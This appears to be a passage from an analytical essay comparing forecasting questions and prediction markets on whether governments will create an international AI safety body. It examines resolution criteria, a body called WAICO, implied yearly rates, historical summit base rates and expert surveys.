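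Metaculus lists four main reasons behind the G7 forecast. One raises the probability, because an AI-related disaster could force governments to cooperate. The other three lower it: the United States may oppose safety agreements, it opposes international oversight, and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes safety regulation. These three all amount to American opposition, which is a weaker reason than it looks because any three of the other G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) would be enough.

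An even smaller step might be enough. Five G7 countries already belong to the network of AI safety institutes. If they gave it a small secretariat and a new legal form, a judge could reasonably decide that a new organisation existed.

Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative ...* (2023) concerns a much more ambitious agency. "Transformative" AI usually means systems that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The question opened in October 2023. In December 2024 the forecast was 50 per cent, with 69 forecasters and a displayed range of 20 to 65 per cent. It was later 42 per cent with 86 forecasters and, according to Metaculus, 47 per cent with 87.

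Forecasters consider a regulator like the IAEA almost as likely as any safety organisation with three G7 members, which is strange because the regulator would be harder to create. The forecast for the regulator allows an extra year, but that hardly makes up for the difference. Forecasters may be reading "like IAEA" loosely, or different people may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

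Manifold's traders are more optimistic and less consistent. *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force ...*, a market on an IAEA-like watchdog being in force by May 2027, was at 64 per cent in December 2025. But a separate market was at only 40 per cent for a global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028, according to a list on Manifold. The first probability shouldn't be higher than the second, because the watchdog would almost certainly count as such an organisation and its deadline is earlier. The same list shows a copy of Metaculus's question about an IAEA-like regulator at 66 per cent, well above any of the Metaculus figures.

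The difference between signing and ratifying matters for treaties between the United States and China. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be ...* requires only the two countries' signatures, and its 19 forecasters gave 35 per cent for 2030. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be bound by the treaty, and its forecast for the same year was 19 per cent, which has since dropped to 12 per cent. If an American president signed a treaty but the Senate never approved it, the first question would resolve yes and the second no. On another Metaculus question, 110 forecasters give only a 5 per cent chance that both countries will sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030.

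### Does WAICO count?

WAICO is a good test of these criteria because dozens of countries have signed its founding agreement but only China is known to have ratified it.

| Question | Does WAICO count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation with three G7 countries (Metaculus) | No | Membership |
| IAEA-like regulator (Metaculus) | Probably not | No announced power to oversee anyone |
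| IAEA-like watchdog in legal force (Manifold) | Disputed | Ratifications, press coverage and a wrong date |
| Binding AI treaty in 2026 (Manifold) | Probably yes | The kind of agreement, not how many states have ratified it |
| Global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation (Manifold) | Disputed | The meaning of "responsible" |

WAICO can't have three G7 members, because no Western country has joined it and Japan is the only G7 country outside the West.

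**An IAEA-like regulator.** Xi Jinping announced WAICO's establishment in July 2026, so its supporters could argue that governments have "established" it. But China has announced no inspectors and no power to regulate developers, so a judge would have to read "oversight" very loosely to answer yes.

**A watchdog in legal force.** Manifold sets out the conditions in some detail:

1. The body must come into legal force before 31 May 2027, according to at least two authoritative news sources.
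2. Several such sources must describe it as similar to the IAEA or modelled on it.
3. Those descriptions must date from after the first ratification.
4. Sources that say it is *not* like the IAEA don't count against it.

The United States and China need not be members. If enough countries ratify WAICO's agreement by April 2027 and two newspapers call it "an IAEA for AI", the market should resolve as yes, even if ten other newspapers explain that WAICO has no inspectors. It should resolve as no if those two newspapers choose a different comparison, although WAICO would be the same.

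The criteria also mistakenly require the news sources to be available by 31 May 2023, where the creator evidently meant 2027. The market links to articles from June 2023, so that date had already passed. On a literal reading the answer has to be no, because no such organisation had been ratified by then. Traders who bought at 64 per cent were betting partly that the creator would apply the intended date.

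**A binding treaty in 2026.** Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* would count a legally binding agreement centred on AI if at least three countries signed it. Its creator gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example that would count and the Bletchley Declaration as one that would not. More than three countries have signed WAICO's agreement. A strict judge could object that it binds nobody until it enters into force, but the creator's examples contrast treaties with declarations, and WAICO's agreement is a treaty.

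**A global organisation.** WAICO could count as responsible for AI safety if its stated aims are enough, but not if responsibility requires authority over developers.

Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty ...* is better worded. It concerns a proposed treaty that would create an international commission and a joint laboratory and ban large training runs elsewhere. The question resolves as yes if the depositary's records show that at least one state deposited its ratification by the end of 2030. WAICO would clearly not qualify because it bans nothing. But a single small country could make the question resolve as yes without changing anything for the companies that build frontier models.

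### What the probabilities mean per year

The questions have different deadlines, so it helps to convert each probability into a yearly rate. If the chance is the same every year, a probability *P* over *t* years corresponds to a yearly rate of:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

A probability of 35 per cent over two and a half years converts to about 16 per cent a year (1 − 0.65<sup>1/2.5</sup> = 0.16).

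| Forecast | Probability | Years left | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three G7 countries, September 2025 | 46% | 3.3 | 17% |
| Three G7 countries, July 2026 | 35% | 2.5 | 16% |
| Three G7 countries, if 49% still holds in December 2026 | 49% | 2.1 | 27% |
| IAEA-like regulator, December 2024 | 50% | 5 | 13% |
| IAEA-like regulator, if 47% still holds in December 2026 | 47% | 3.1 | 19% |
| IAEA-like watchdog in force, December 2025 | 64% | 1.5 | 49% |

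The drop in the G7 question from 46 to 35 per cent mostly reflects the shorter time left rather than growing pessimism, as the implied yearly rate barely changed. At a constant 17 per cent a year, the probability would have fallen to about 38 per cent by July 2026. The rise to 49 per cent, by contrast, implies a much higher yearly rate. It might reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the US-China incident channel, or only a few forecasters changing their minds.

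Past summit series give a rough comparison. The CSCE, the G7, the G20 and the nuclear summits together produced three institutions in about 37 years of meetings, or 8 per cent a year, counting each series only until it founded an institution or ended. Adding the BRICS summits and the cyberspace conferences brings the total to five in about 46 years, or 11 per cent a year. At those rates, the AI summits would have a 15 to 21 per cent chance of producing some standing institution in the two years to the end of 2028.

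The Metaculus forecasts for the G7 question are about twice the rate in the historical cases, or more. Some of the gap is reasonable, because an organisation founded outside the summits would also count. But the organisation must focus on safety and include three G7 countries, requirements the historical cases did not have to meet, and those cases are biased towards series that people remember. The 35 per cent forecast is easier to defend than the 49 per cent forecast. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI might also give a figure close to 35 per cent.

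A constant yearly rate is a simplification, because governments are more likely to announce something at a summit than in an ordinary month. Only two AI summits are due before the end of 2028. If the 49 per cent probability depended entirely on those two, each would need about a 29 per cent chance of creating an organisation. About 2 per cent of the G7's yearly summits have created one.

### Questions about the summits themselves

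Forecasters have rarely asked what a particular AI summit would produce. Apart from the Bletchley question, the most precise attempt came from RyanBeck (2023), who asked how many of the AI developers that published safety policies before the Bletchley summit would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. Fifteen people made forecasts. The answer "one" resolved as yes, and "four" and "five" resolved as no. A statement of intent is easy to check, but it is little evidence of whether a company changed its behaviour.

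The resolution criteria for the Paris summit were worse. Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety ...* had ten traders and a probability of 56 per cent. It would resolve as yes if governments cancelled or refused at least as many earlier commitments and proposals as there were new ones. Nobody had decided, for example, whether Britain's refusal to sign the final statement should count as a cancelled commitment. If there were no new commitments, the result could depend on how the most-read newspaper article about the summit described work on extreme risks.

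Traders did better on whether anyone would set up a global AI agency in London, modelled on the IAEA, by January 2026. The chance shown on Manifold was 8 per cent, and nobody did. There appears to be no public forecasting question on whether the 2027 Geneva summit will create a secretariat or any other standing institution.

### What experts say

No survey or expert panel appears to have published a probability that the AI summits will lead to an international institution. The nearest thing is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026.

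CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines a strong institution better than any of the forecasting sites do. Respondents rate how likely it is that, by 2035, a treaty will be in force that puts binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI, with a means of verification or enforcement that goes "beyond voluntary reporting", as the IAEA's safeguards do. Nothing WAICO's founders have announced would make it qualify. But the possible answers run from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and two people who choose "unlikely" may mean 10 and 40 per cent, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for them.

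The main results are gloomy. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80 per cent of respondents placed the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 29. A score of 100 meant that all major countries followed common rules with enforcement, which is far more than a small secretariat would need. The largest group thought that if a binding framework did emerge, an agreement between the United States and China would most likely have driven it. This answer doesn't show whether they expect such a framework to emerge.

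In a CFR survey of 350 experts, more than 70 per cent said that a serious accident, if it happened, would make AI governance more coherent. Respondents gave similar support to a binding treaty. The questionnaire did not ask them to choose the most likely trigger, so Brandt and Segal go too far in their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, when they write that more than 70 per cent see an accident as "the most likely trigger for change".

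The sample is also narrow. Eighty-four per cent of those who gave their location were in North America, and 41 per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. The respondents know international relations well, but they may underestimate what governments elsewhere are willing to start without the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a separate survey of nearly 450 experts, also describes a decline of the present multilateral system over the next ten years.

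The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a check on the argument that a disaster will produce an institution. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the panel gave even odds that it will come by 2035. That implies a chance of about 31 per cent by that year, and the chance before 2030 must be lower. Anyone who gives 47 per cent to an IAEA-like regulator before 2030 must therefore expect governments to act without a disaster of that size, or think disasters more likely than the panel does.

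In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought about 20 professional forecasters and specialists together for two days to compare ways of reducing AI risk. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the results had only "low to moderate resilience".

### Thin markets and distant deadlines

Having few forecasters is a serious weakness. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) notes that more bettors make a market more accurate, both in theory and in practice. By December 2025, about 20 people had traded a total of about 690 units of play money in the Manifold watchdog market. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have bet more than all those traders combined had in two and a half years.

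Real-money markets don't help much when very little money is traded. In Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, a market that ended in May 2026, seven people traded $72. The price of "yes" fell from 65 cents to 38 in under three hours, and the last trade was worth about $20. The two governments announced an incident channel in September, four months after the market ended, so it didn't count.

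Distant deadlines cause a different problem, because forecasters wait years to learn whether they were right and have little reason to update their numbers. We also have hardly any track record to judge them by. Only the 2025 part of the US-China treaty question has resolved. Forecasters had put it at 1 per cent and were right, but the question was easy. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecast of 70 per cent from a poor one of 60. Far fewer questions than that have resolved on AI institutions.

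Most of the questions also measure only whether an organisation exists. An office with three employees could settle the G7 question as yes without examining any AI models. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development ...* is an exception, since it requires a halt with serious enforcement. Its nine traders put the chance at 23 per cent by the end of 2033. A new organisation also might not last. Metaculus gives the Global Partnership on AI, which governments founded in 2020, a 33 per cent chance of being active in 2031, though only 14 people have forecast.

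Between these extremes, a forecasting site could ask whether, by the end of 2028, staff of an international body will have tested a frontier model before its release and shared the results with at least two governments. The answer would be easy to check, and a yes would mean the body had done some work.
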